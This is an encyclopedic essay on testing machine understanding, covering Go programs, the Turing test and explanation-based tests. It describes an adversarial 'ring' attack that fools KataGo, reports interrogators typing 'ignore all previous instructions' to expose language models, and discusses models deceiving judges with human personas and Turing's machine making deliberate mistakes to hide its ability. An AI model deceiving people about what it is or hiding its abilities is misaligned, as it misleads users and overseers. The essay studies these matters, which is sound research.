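# Teaching, Explaining and Spotting Bad Questions as Tests of Machine Understanding

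## Why winning a game is not taken as proof of understanding

The question of machine understanding, in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, is whether a computer system that gives good answers also grasps the subject. Discussion usually starts with game-playing programs, because a game shows clearly who plays better. A program beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016, but many observers did not accept these wins as proof of understanding. They have looked for better evidence in whether a system can teach what it knows, explain it, and notice when a question is flawed.

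### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Stones of one colour joined along the lines form a group. The empty crossings next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last one captures the group and removes its stones.

Those are nearly all the rules, but a game with short rules can still be hard for a computer. *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, which the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote for Scientific American during the 2016 match, estimates the number of possible games as b^d, where b is roughly how many moves a player can choose from each turn and d is roughly how many moves a game lasts. Chess, with b near 35 and d near 80, has about 10¹²³ possible games. Go, with b near 250 and d near 150, has about 10³⁶⁰, too many for any machine to search.

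In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, then among the top three players in the world, by four games to one. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo chooses moves without searching every possible line of play. It has two neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions whose numerical weights change in training. The policy network gives each possible move in a position a probability, so the program need follow only the promising ones. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the program need not follow every line to the end of the game. The program uses both networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. It tries likely moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, carries those scores back to the moves that led there,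 and then explores whichever moves now look best. DeepMind trained the policy network first to predict the moves people had played, using 30 million positions from 160,000 games, and then by having it play against itself. It trained the value network on another 30 million positions from self-play.

None of these parts of AlphaGo contains a sentence about Go. Koch contrasted AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM program that won the 1997 chess match. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its method for judging positions by hand and could add a rule whenever they wanted, whereas AlphaGo's knowledge is stored in its weights.

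When AlphaGo played the thirty-seventh move of the second game, two commentators wondered whether they had misread the move or the machine had malfunctioned. The move turned out to anchor the centre of the board, and AlphaGo won. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI's Language Problem* (2016), DeepMind's David Silver later said that his team had been as surprised as everyone else. All they could see was the program's estimated odds of winning, which had hardly changed. Days of analysis showed that the program had put the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000, and that the move had led to an unusually strong position in its practice games. Neither finding is the kind of reason a Go teacher would give for the move.

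In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that had learned the game in three days with no human examples. REINS's *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, a post from a Utrecht research project, objected that "The machine cannot communicate its knowledge", and that people can access this knowledge only by playing against the machine. The post added that human knowledge of Go is largely explicit, since people discuss it and write it down. DeepMind had credited AlphaGo Zero with a sophisticated understanding of Go concepts. In *Deep learning vs deep positions*, an exchange on a mathematicians' mailing list, Bill Gosper (2018) asked how anyone could know that unless the program could articulate those concepts. He guessed that its knowledge amounted to millions of special cases, perhaps with a bug or two.

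Others on the list doubted that people are much better at explaining their decisions. One correspondent remarked that the reasons doctors and financial planners offer are often made up afterwards. Another passed on a story, possibly apocryphal, that the chess champion Alexander Alekhine explained his own strong moves in ways that later analysis showed to be bogus. Expert Go players, too, can find it hard to say why they chose a move. A player may understand a move without being able to explain it, so the lack of an explanation is weak evidence against understanding. To show that a machine didn't understand the game, the critics needed a mistake in play that nobody who understood the game would make, and four years later they had one.

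### The ring that beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program built on the same plan as AlphaGo's successors, and in 2022 it was the strongest that anyone could download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat it. The attacker learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. It first won through a scoring trick that got KataGo to pass too early when playing without search. The researchers blocked the trick with a rule about passing and trained again. The new attacker steers KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. For most of such a game, KataGo's value network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

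KataGo's strength depends on its "visits", roughly the number of positions it tries out before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour a move on expensive home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. More search helps KataGo, but only slowly. The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player. *Human games*, the team's archive of matches, records that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another.

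The strategy is also simple enough for a person to carry out. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help against the top KataGo bot on an online Go server. He won 14 games out of 15. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human player would almost never lose. Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* (2023) reported his estimate that an intermediate player could do the same. Other people have since used the ring against several leading programs.

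In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered a conjecture about what goes wrong inside the network. The network seems to count liberties by passing information from stone to stone along a group. Around a large ring this process never ends, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and a doomed group looks safe. Small rings cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers of the network can cover them entirely. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a later post about attempts to repair the fault, Wu added that large rings are rare in self-play and that skill at ordinary capturing races does not seem to carry over to them. If Wu is right, the network never had the concept of a liberty, only a procedure that gives the same answer for nearly every group in a normal game.

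Attempts to fix this weakness have only partly worked. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and within months the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: later KataGo networks trained on far more ring positions, a network trained through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a vision transformer, in case the old kind of network was to blame. At 65,536 visits, new attackers won 56% of games against the May 2024 KataGo, 42% against the network from the nine rounds and 78% against the transformer. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined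 the two kinds of network and cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games by the old attacker, and an attacker trained against the new design might do better.

Ladders, like rings, are an elementary idea that such programs find hard. In a ladder, one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board, and beginners soon learn to see where the chase will end. According to DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, quoted in the exchange with Gosper, the program mastered ladders only late in training. KataGo's designers mark the stones that a ladder can catch and give this information to their program, rather than waiting for it to learn to find them.

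In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus took the KataGo games as a reminder that "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers in a network, not to conceptual depth. That is fair, but one blind spot hardly shows that a program understands nothing, since people have blind spots too. The more telling difference is in how people and networks learn to correct them. Tseng and colleagues observe that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against the ring. A sentence or two is enough, because the novice already knows what a liberty is and only has to count. The networks trained on a great many examples and learned to deal with those rings, but still could not deal with the next one.

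### Performance, competence, understanding

*Performance* is what a system does on a task, such as its win rate or exam score. *Competence* is the underlying capacity that performance may reveal, hide or imitate. When a tired master blunders, the game hides the master's competence. KataGo's play in ordinary games looks like competence at judging whether groups are safe, but its judgement fails when a large ring of stones appears.

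*Understanding* is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. In Go, that means seeing how a group's liberties affect whether it survives, and how its survival affects who owns the corner. People disagree about whether understanding requires more than this. *Reasoning* is the activity of working out an answer in steps from what one knows, rather than remembering it or relying on resemblance to past cases.

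A *large language model*, or language model for short, is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer and act. Because of such models, the complaint that game programs cannot explain their moves is out of date. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) still calls ordinary chess engines "silent experts", but it presents a system, QUEEN, that joins the network of one such engine to a small language model. QUEEN plays at an estimated rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730, and writes out reasons for its moves. The quality of those reasons is harder to judge. Bhaskar and colleagues used playing strength as a stand-in for the accuracy of the advice, tested QUEEN's predicted lines of play on puzzles, and had a language model judge the coherence of the prose. A program could do well on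 all three measures and still explain a good move incorrectly.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, trained a language model called LoGos that reasons in words about Go positions and plays at about professional level. Several top amateurs judged 96.5% of its moves correct, but only 55.6% of its explanations. Of the 218 correct moves they looked at, 37 had a wrong explanation and 60 had one too vague to judge.

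Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, trained the smaller LoGos model further on Go vocabulary and tested whether it could recognize "atari", a move that leaves an enemy group with a single liberty. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ only in where one stone stands, so that the same move gives atari in one position and not in the other. The model labelled both correctly in 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it answered "atari" both times. The result comes from one small model after one course of training, so it is weak evidence about language models in general. But it does show that a system can play strong moves without reliably recognizing the concepts behind them, even after training on the vocabulary.

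### Three tests

Suppose, then, that someone wants to know whether a Go program understands Go, and will not settle for its win rate.

The *teaching test* is the proposal that a system understands a subject if its teaching enables a learner to do new things unaided. For example, a program could coach a beginner for a month, and the beginner would then try to solve new positions without it. The test looks for transfer, meaning success on problems that differ from those practised or taught. Success on the lesson positions would count for little, because the beginner may have memorised them. AlphaGo could have coached only by pointing at good moves. Strong players have still learned from programs that give no verbal explanation, so it is unclear how much of the understanding in such lessons comes from the pupil.

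The *explanation test* is the proposal that a system understands a subject if it can say why its answers are right. Suppose a Go program is coaching a beginner, who asks what is good about a move it played. A proper answer might be that the move leaves White's group one liberty, that White must spend a turn saving it, and that Black then gets to the open corner first. "It wins 61% of the time" does not answer the question, and neither does a printout of the search. Gary Snethen pointed out to Gosper that AlphaGo Zero could be made to show the lines it had tried and the value it gave each, but not why one position was better than another. The beginner could also ask how the program came to pick the move. That question is about the program rather than the game, and a program might be able to answer only one of the two.

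The *mis-posed question test* is the proposal that a system reasons if it notices, unprompted, that a question has no proper answer. A mis-posed question rests on a falsehood, contradicts itself, lacks needed information or makes no sense. For example, a tester could show a program a Go diagram in which a white group has no liberties but is still on the board, and ask for Black's best move. No legal game can reach that position, because the white stones would have been removed when they lost their last liberty. A beginner who has learned the capture rule knows enough to object. AlphaGo's networks would return move probabilities and a chance of winning for any arrangement of stones, because they have no other kind of output. A programmer could add a check that rejects such diagrams, but it would be evidence of the programmer's knowledge. A language model can write the objection, but to pass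 it must do so without a hint and must not object to sound positions.

How much passing a test would prove depends on an older disagreement about minds. One view, which comes from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, is that a wide enough conversation is all the evidence anyone needs. Others look for the ability to explain why something is so and to answer questions about it. Some philosophers maintain that no behaviour is enough, because a system could produce every right word and move without understanding any of them.

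## The view that a searching conversation is test enough

On one view, a machine has shown that it understands if it can respond well throughout a long, unrestricted conversation with someone who is trying to catch it out. The view goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who described the game now called the Turing test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

### The imitation game

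The game starts with three people. An interrogator types questions to a man and a woman, who sit apart and are known only as X and Y, and must finally say which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Typing that she is the woman would not help, since the man can type the same. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man. Researchers now usually have a machine and a person of either sex each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

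Turing put this question in place of "Can machines think?" because he saw no good way to answer the original. Relying on the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" would mean settling the matter by opinion poll, which he thought absurd. The game at least has a result that people can count. Typing also hides the machine's body and voice, so they don't count against it. He did not offer the game as a definition of thinking. He granted that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person's and so play badly, and replied only that nobody need worry about this if a machine played well. Failing the game therefore settles little, though passing it counts in a machine's favour. In an introduction to the paper, Jack Copeland quotes the logician Robin Gandy, a friend of Turing's, as saying that Turing meant it less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as propaganda.

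Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Some writers treat this figure as the pass mark, though Turing gave it only as a prediction.

Turing's sample questions range from chess to poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing did not mention the error, but later in the paper he explained that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The game therefore rewards a machine for hiding some of its abilities.

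### The sonnet examination

The same paper describes a second test, in which the machine does not have to pass as human. Turing was answering the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already use an oral examination, or viva voce, to discover whether someone really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". This examination is the imitation game without the human competitor.

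In his example the candidate has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate says that it wouldn't scan, which is correct, because the line would lose a syllable. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan. The candidate agrees, but says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then gets the candidate to agree that Mr Pickwick, a Dickens character, reminds people of Christmas in a way, and argues that Christmas is a winter's day and that Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The candidate doubts that the examiner is serious, and replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

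Someone who had memorised a commentary on the poem might have the first answer ready, but hardly anyone would have prepared the last. To give it, the candidate has to know what the phrase would suggest to the person addressed and notice that the examiner has swapped a typical day for an unusual one.

The examination therefore requires explanation, decades before the AI researcher Roger Schank proposed explanation as a test in its own right. It also comes close to the mis-posed question test, because the candidate challenges the examiner's argument. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* credits Turing with seeing that the sign of thought is a responsive answer rather than a correct one. The reply "I don't think you're serious" isn't really a correct answer, but only someone who had followed the argument would say it at that point.

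Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and he ruled out only practical demonstrations. An examiner could also ask what the poem's fifteenth line adds, to see whether the candidate objects that a sonnet has fourteen. They could ask for a lesson in scansion and then try to scan a new line themselves, but this would be an inadequate test of teaching, because an examiner who already knows how to scan could succeed without learning anything from the lesson.

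The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport doubts whether such answers should be taken at face value when a language model gives them. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), he recalls that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation. ChatGPT replied that the person's first name, Vera, is a woman's name. Rapaport asks whether that was the real reason or a story made up afterwards. His doubt is fair, but it is a weaker objection to the sonnet examination. Fortnow was asking ChatGPT to explain itself, whereas "It wouldn't scan" is a claim about the poem, which anyone can check by counting syllables, wherever the answer came from.

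### Dennett's defence

Turing's main argument for accepting conversation as evidence of thinking was that people accept it from one another. On the strictest reading of Jefferson's demand, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. People avoid that conclusion by adopting what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected most critics to accept his test rather than give up the convention. The two cases differ somewhat, since people also know that others have brains and childhoods much like their own. But critics who dismiss a machine's conversation still have to explain what the same conversation would be evidence of if it came from a person.

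The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that conversation is a far harder test than it looks. *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010), a blogger's review of his collected essays, explains that to sound intelligent, a speaker needs experience of the world, some humour, a feel for why someone is asking, and many other abilities that people use too easily to notice. In *Can Machines Think?*, an essay first published in 1985, Dennett (2004) complained that people "mis-imagine the test by orders of magnitude". They picture a few minutes of chat, but the rules let the interrogator raise any topic and follow up any answer.

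The essay proposes a test for great cities to show how a short test can indicate much more than it checks. A city passes if, on any day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them will almost certainly offer thousands of other things that nobody checked. A small town could cheat by hiring some musicians and a cook and renting a Rembrandt, though Dennett could not imagine why it would want to. Cheating is harder to dismiss with language models, because their makers train them on enormous amounts of human conversation, including many examinations. An interrogator who wants to learn anything from them has to ask for things that nobody could have prepared in advance.

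In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett also rejected the common charge that the test is behaviouristic, meaning that it treats thinking as nothing more than behaving in certain ways. He argued that whatever thinking is, it should have observable effects, and the test looks for those effects. He compared the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which leaves no doubt about whether the ball went through. If conversation is only evidence, a freak counterexample matters less, such as the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine that looks up every reply in a stored table. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber answered Block by arguing that the table could not physically exist.

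### What judges asked when researchers ran the test

In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008), Dennett called the test Turing's "conversation-stopper" and noted that contests had put it to a use Turing never intended. The best known was the Loebner Prize, an annual competition for chatbots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the prize's twentieth-century entrants as nowhere near the standard Turing had in mind, and judges could expose them with fairly crude questions.

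Language models have done much better. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes an experiment first reported in 2025. Each interrogator chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then said which was the person and why. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games.

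The programs were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. In some games the researchers told a model little more than that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In others they also gave it the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the program as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

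| Program | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

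Across both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in 73% of games. The last column comes from a later replication with 205 more Prolific workers and 396 games, each lasting the full 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The conversations were nearly three times as long, but interrogators still could not reliably identify the person.

Turing forecast a 70% chance of a correct verdict, so a program needs to win only 30% of its games to meet his forecast. GPT-4.5 won 36% overall without a persona. The forecast is a poor pass mark because ELIZA, a set of canned rules from the 1960s, fell only three percentage points short of it among the Prolific workers.

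The transcripts help to explain the results. Jones and Bergen sorted the interrogators' questions by type, and one game could count under several types. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, a figure that includes questions about the news. Questions like those of Turing's examiner must have been even rarer. When interrogators gave reasons for their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went.

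Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried to override the program's instructions with a line like "ignore all previous instructions". Nonsense is a crude kind of mis-posed question, so this result hints that mis-posed questions are useful. The evidence is weak, because few interrogators tried these approaches and, as Jones and Bergen point out, those who did may have been better judges.

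Interrogators also took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human, and these verdicts were among the most accurate, because the models know more than most people do. The same ignorance would lose marks in an examination. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

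These findings show that strangers with no special training or reward seldom probe, even when they know that one of the two witnesses is a machine. This doesn't refute Dennett, who was defending a conversation in which the interrogator does probe. Jones and Bergen suggest trying expert interrogators, paying for correct verdicts and holding sessions that last hours.

### Deception and the judge

In 1995 the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that their field should stop treating the Turing test as a goal. Sugawara and Tsugita describe three of Hayes and Ford's complaints in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023).

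One problem is that nobody can tell what a pass has tested. The machine may be intelligent, or the interrogator may not have been clever enough to ask anything revealing. Jones and Bergen's figures support this, since Llama with the persona won 45% of its games against undergraduates and 65% against Prolific workers, with nearly the same instructions. Dennett would look for better interrogators. Rapaport cites his distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and only the second is a serious test. That seems right, but someone now has to decide which questions are searching, and for that they need some idea of what understanding involves, which Turing had hoped to avoid arguing about.

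Another complaint is that the test rewards deception. One winner of the Loebner Prize mistyped words on purpose, then backspaced to correct them at human speed. The persona in Jones and Bergen's experiment served a similar purpose, and in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says that for the models the test is "a game about lying". Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks cannot fully explain success, because to reach 50% a program has to seem more human than the actual person half the time. They also admit that the people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Deceiving a judge does take some grasp of what judges expect, but in this experiment the researchers supplied much of it in the prompt. Knowing what judges expect is also weak evidence that a program understands sonnets or Go.

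Hayes and Ford's remaining complaint is that people can fail the test too. Loebner judges once mistook a person for a machine because they wrote long, informative paragraphs. Turing's defenders can accept this, since they never claimed that failing proves anything. But the fact that people can fail is a reason not to rank systems by their scores in the game.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks the judge's influence on the result is the point of the test. Sugawara and Tsugita explain her reading by comparison with colour. On a simple theory, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. On Proudfoot's reading, a machine is likewise intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. Philosophers call such properties response-dependent. Her reading has support in a 1948 report, where Turing wrote that whether people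 regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He added that one man might find an object intelligent while another, who had worked out the rules of its behaviour, did not.

Proudfoot's reading explains why Turing wanted average interrogators rather than experts. But KataGo, the Go program that attackers beat with a ring of stones, is a problem for it as an account of understanding. KataGo appeared to understand which groups were safe to nearly everyone who watched it play. Its blind spot for large rings existed before anyone found it, and people who learned of it learned something about KataGo, not only about their own reactions. Proudfoot could answer that intelligence depends on the judge's reaction even if understanding a particular subject does not, but then the imitation game would not be a test of that understanding.

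Rapaport accepts much of Proudfoot's reading. He divides judges into the credulous, who chat with a language model and take it to be intelligent, and the incredulous, who bring a list of what intelligence requires and look for gaps. Language models have passed with the credulous but, he thinks, failed with the incredulous. His list has 18 items, including planning, memory of earlier conversations, a concern for truth and a model of the world. He warned in January 2026 that it might soon be out of date, and parts of it are, since language models now plan and carry out long tasks as agents.

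Rapaport, though, cares less about what intelligence really is than about how people treat machines that seem to have it. He once searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, and the AI summary at the top of the results merged two men with that name, describing an actor and comedian who was also a professor of science and technology policy. Rapaport was impressed until he checked. Millions of people read such summaries without checking, and he wants them to be as sceptical of them as they should be of another person's word.

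General scepticism is good advice, but it doesn't establish whether a system understands the subject, and how much to trust the system depends partly on that. When a tutor has explained one problem correctly, scepticism doesn't help the pupil judge whether the next explanation will be right too.

### Dropping the disguise

A tester who objects to the deception in Turing's test can keep the questions and stop asking the machine to pass for human. In The New Yorker in 2014, Gary Marcus proposed that a program watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why a character did what she did. In 2016 he and Praveen Paritosh suggested collecting the questions from many people, so that they would cover what viewers expect one another to take from a story. This comprehension challenge keeps much of Turing's oral examination. The material is new, the questions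 can ask for reasons, and a program gains nothing by making deliberate typing errors. But if the questions are fixed beforehand, the tester cannot follow up an odd answer, as the examiner did with Mr Pickwick.

Sugawara and Tsugita propose a different fix that keeps the judge. They want testers to state exactly what they are testing, including the skill, the kind of text and the intended use. They count a system as understanding language under those conditions if an average observer who has seen its results thinks it is likely enough that the system understands. The people who want to use the system choose the conditions and agree on how to interpret the results. For the sonnet, the condition might be explaining the choice of words in short poems, and a pass would not show that the system understands contracts or jokes.

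Marcus's challenge is meant to test comprehension in general, and supporting a claim that broad takes a wide range of questions. Sugawara and Tsugita's test supports a narrower claim that is easier to check, but the questioner can no longer ask about anything, and that freedom was Dennett's reason for trusting conversation. In both tests, a program faces a mis-posed question only if someone thought to include one.

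## The view that to understand is to be able to give an account

Turing's examiner wanted the candidate to say why one phrase worked in the sonnet and another did not. Many philosophers think this ability to give an account of why something is so, and what follows from it, separates people who understand from people who merely get things right. Several researchers have turned this idea into tests for machines.

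### Plato's cook and Brandom's parrot

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that rhetoric is a knack, like cookery, rather than a craft. A cook learns from experience what people enjoy eating but cannot say why it pleases them, whereas a physician knows what health is and why a treatment restores it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* traces the same contrast through other dialogues. In the *Laws*, doctors who treat slaves work from experience and give no reasons, while doctors who treat free people explain the treatment to win their cooperation. The slaves' doctors laugh at the others for trying to turn patients into physicians. Aristotle later made the ability to teach a sign of knowledge.

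In the *Meno*, Plato gives a reason why the explanation matters even when both kinds of doctor prescribe the same medicine. He compares true opinions to statues that run away unless someone ties them down, and says we tie an opinion down by working out why it is true. A doctor who knows only that a drug usually works can't tell which patient it will harm. Plato didn't think being able to explain was enough, though. In the *Charmides*, Socrates would test a physician on whether what he says is true and whether what he does is right.

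The American philosopher Robert Brandom applies a similar idea to single words. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000) he imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may do this as reliably as a child, or more so. But the child also knows that a red thing is coloured and isn't green, and that anything scarlet is red. The parrot draws no conclusions from its squawk and treats nothing as evidence against it. Brandom concludes that the parrot has no concept of red, because having a concept means knowing what using it commits the speaker to and what would justify using it.

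Unlike Brandom's parrot, a language model will readily write that scarlet things are red and that red things aren't green. Someone who thinks the model understands nothing therefore needs a different argument, or has to show that its inferences fail somewhere.

### Six abilities

The British philosopher Alison Hills spelled out what an understanding person can do in *Understanding Why* (2016). Suppose that one thing is the reason for another. For example, a metal lid stuck on a glass jar turns easily after a minute under the hot tap, because metal expands more than glass when heated. Hills's list says that someone who understands why the lid came loose can, in the right circumstances, do the following:

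1. Follow another person's explanation. Told about the expansion, they see what it has to do with the lid's grip.
2. Explain it in their own words, perhaps by saying that the lid grew more than the jar did.
3. Get from the reason to the fact. Knowing how metal and glass expand, they work out that hot water should free the lid.
4. Do the same in a similar case. Metal also shrinks more than glass as it cools, so they expect the lid to be tighter when the jar comes out of the fridge.
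5. Get from the fact to the reason. When the hot water frees the lid, they pick out the heat, not the wetness.
6. Do that in a similar case too. Asked why a wheelwright heats an iron tyre before fitting it to a wooden wheel, they say that the hot tyre is big enough to go on and grips as it cools.

Hills calls this "cognitive control". A child who has only a parent's word for it can repeat "because metal expands more than glass" and still not know what the fridge will do to the lid. This is why Hills thinks understanding takes more than believing a true explanation. The fourth and sixth abilities are the most useful to a tester because they require applying what was learned to a new case, and memorising the explanation of the lid isn't enough for that.

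Some philosophers doubt that these abilities set understanding apart from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports Emily Sullivan's objection that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. To know that a traffic light is red, a driver must be able to notice when it isn't. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial", since scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another. If Sullivan and Khalifa are right, understanding why the lid came loose may amount to knowing the cause well. But a tester would still have to ask about the fridge, because the child's sentence alone doesn't show how well a speaker knows the cause.

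### Schank's explanation test

Roger Schank, then at Yale, proposed explanation as a test for computers in *Explanation Patterns* (1986). He thought of understanding as a scale that runs from making sense, through cognitive understanding, to complete empathy. A program that reads a news story and summarises it is making sense of it. A program with cognitive understanding might read about a plane crash, compare it with earlier crashes and suggest a cause. Complete empathy is the kind of understanding that very old friends may have of each other. Schank doubted that computers would get that far, since they don't share people's experiences.

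To pass the test, a program must give an account of what it did, and higher levels of understanding require fuller accounts. For cognitive understanding, the program must explain why it reached its conclusion, which hypotheses it rejected and why, and how past experience led it to its hypotheses. Schank gave no criteria for grading these explanations, so someone has to judge whether they are good enough for the level. A program that passes at one level understands at that level but may not understand at the next.

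His students Alex Kass, David Leake and Christopher Owens built SWALE, a program that illustrates his idea. Swale was a champion racehorse that died suddenly in 1984, days after winning a major race. One of the explanations the program tried came from the death of Jim Fixx, a well-known runner whose heart failed while he was jogging. The program adapted this explanation by replacing jogging with racing, and produced the hypothesis that the horse had a hidden heart defect. Applying a known explanation to a similar case is the sixth ability on Hills's list.

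Schank's test has a weakness that Plato's doesn't, because Schank also asks the program about itself, whereas Socrates asks the physician about health. A program could be right about the horse but wrong about how it came to suspect a heart defect, or have no record of how it did. People often can't say how they came up with a good idea, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand it.

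### Predict, act, explain, rebuild

In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson propose explanation as one of four tests of a system's understanding, along with predicting how something behaves, achieving goals with it and re-creating it. Their example is a small electronic circuit that adds three binary digits, with delays between some of its parts.

For prediction, the tester gives the values at some points in the circuit and asks for the values at others. This can mean inferring inputs from outputs as well as outputs from inputs. An AND gate gives 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so a system told that the output is 1 should be able to infer both inputs. For goal achievement, the system might have to set one output to 1 before the tenth time step while keeping another point at 0, using only two of the three inputs. It has to work back from the goal and allow for the delays.

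A good explanation picks out the cause that matters. Suppose an AND gate switches to 1 when its second input changes, its first input having been 1 all along. Both inputs are necessary, but the explanation should name the second. A printout of everything the system knows about the circuit would include this cause but would not be a good explanation, because the system would not have selected it. Bieger and Thórisson accept an explanation in any notation, or even a demonstration. They would also keep asking "why?", since the answers help show whether the system has memorised statements or has a model it can reason with.

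Re-creation is a design task. An OR gate gives 1 when at least one input is 1, and the system might have to build one from an AND gate and three NOT gates, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. It can do this by reversing both inputs, feeding them to the AND gate and reversing the result. The output is then 0 only when both original inputs were 0, as with an OR gate.

Bieger and Thórisson want to map which parts of the circuit the system can handle and which it can't, rather than add the results up into one score. They warn that a failure needs diagnosis, since a system that gets the backward questions wrong may know the circuit well but be bad at reasoning from effects to causes. Passing one kind of test is weak evidence of understanding, because a system can often predict well from correlations alone. They think a system without understanding is unlikely to pass all four kinds. This seems right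 for a circuit that is new to the system, but it is less clear for a standard adder, since many textbooks include its design and explain it.

### What-if questions

A tide table predicts high water very well, but you can't use it to work out what the tides would be like if the Earth had two moons. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) puts questions of this kind at the top level of its test. The paper builds on the work of the philosopher Henk de Regt, a co-author, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations.

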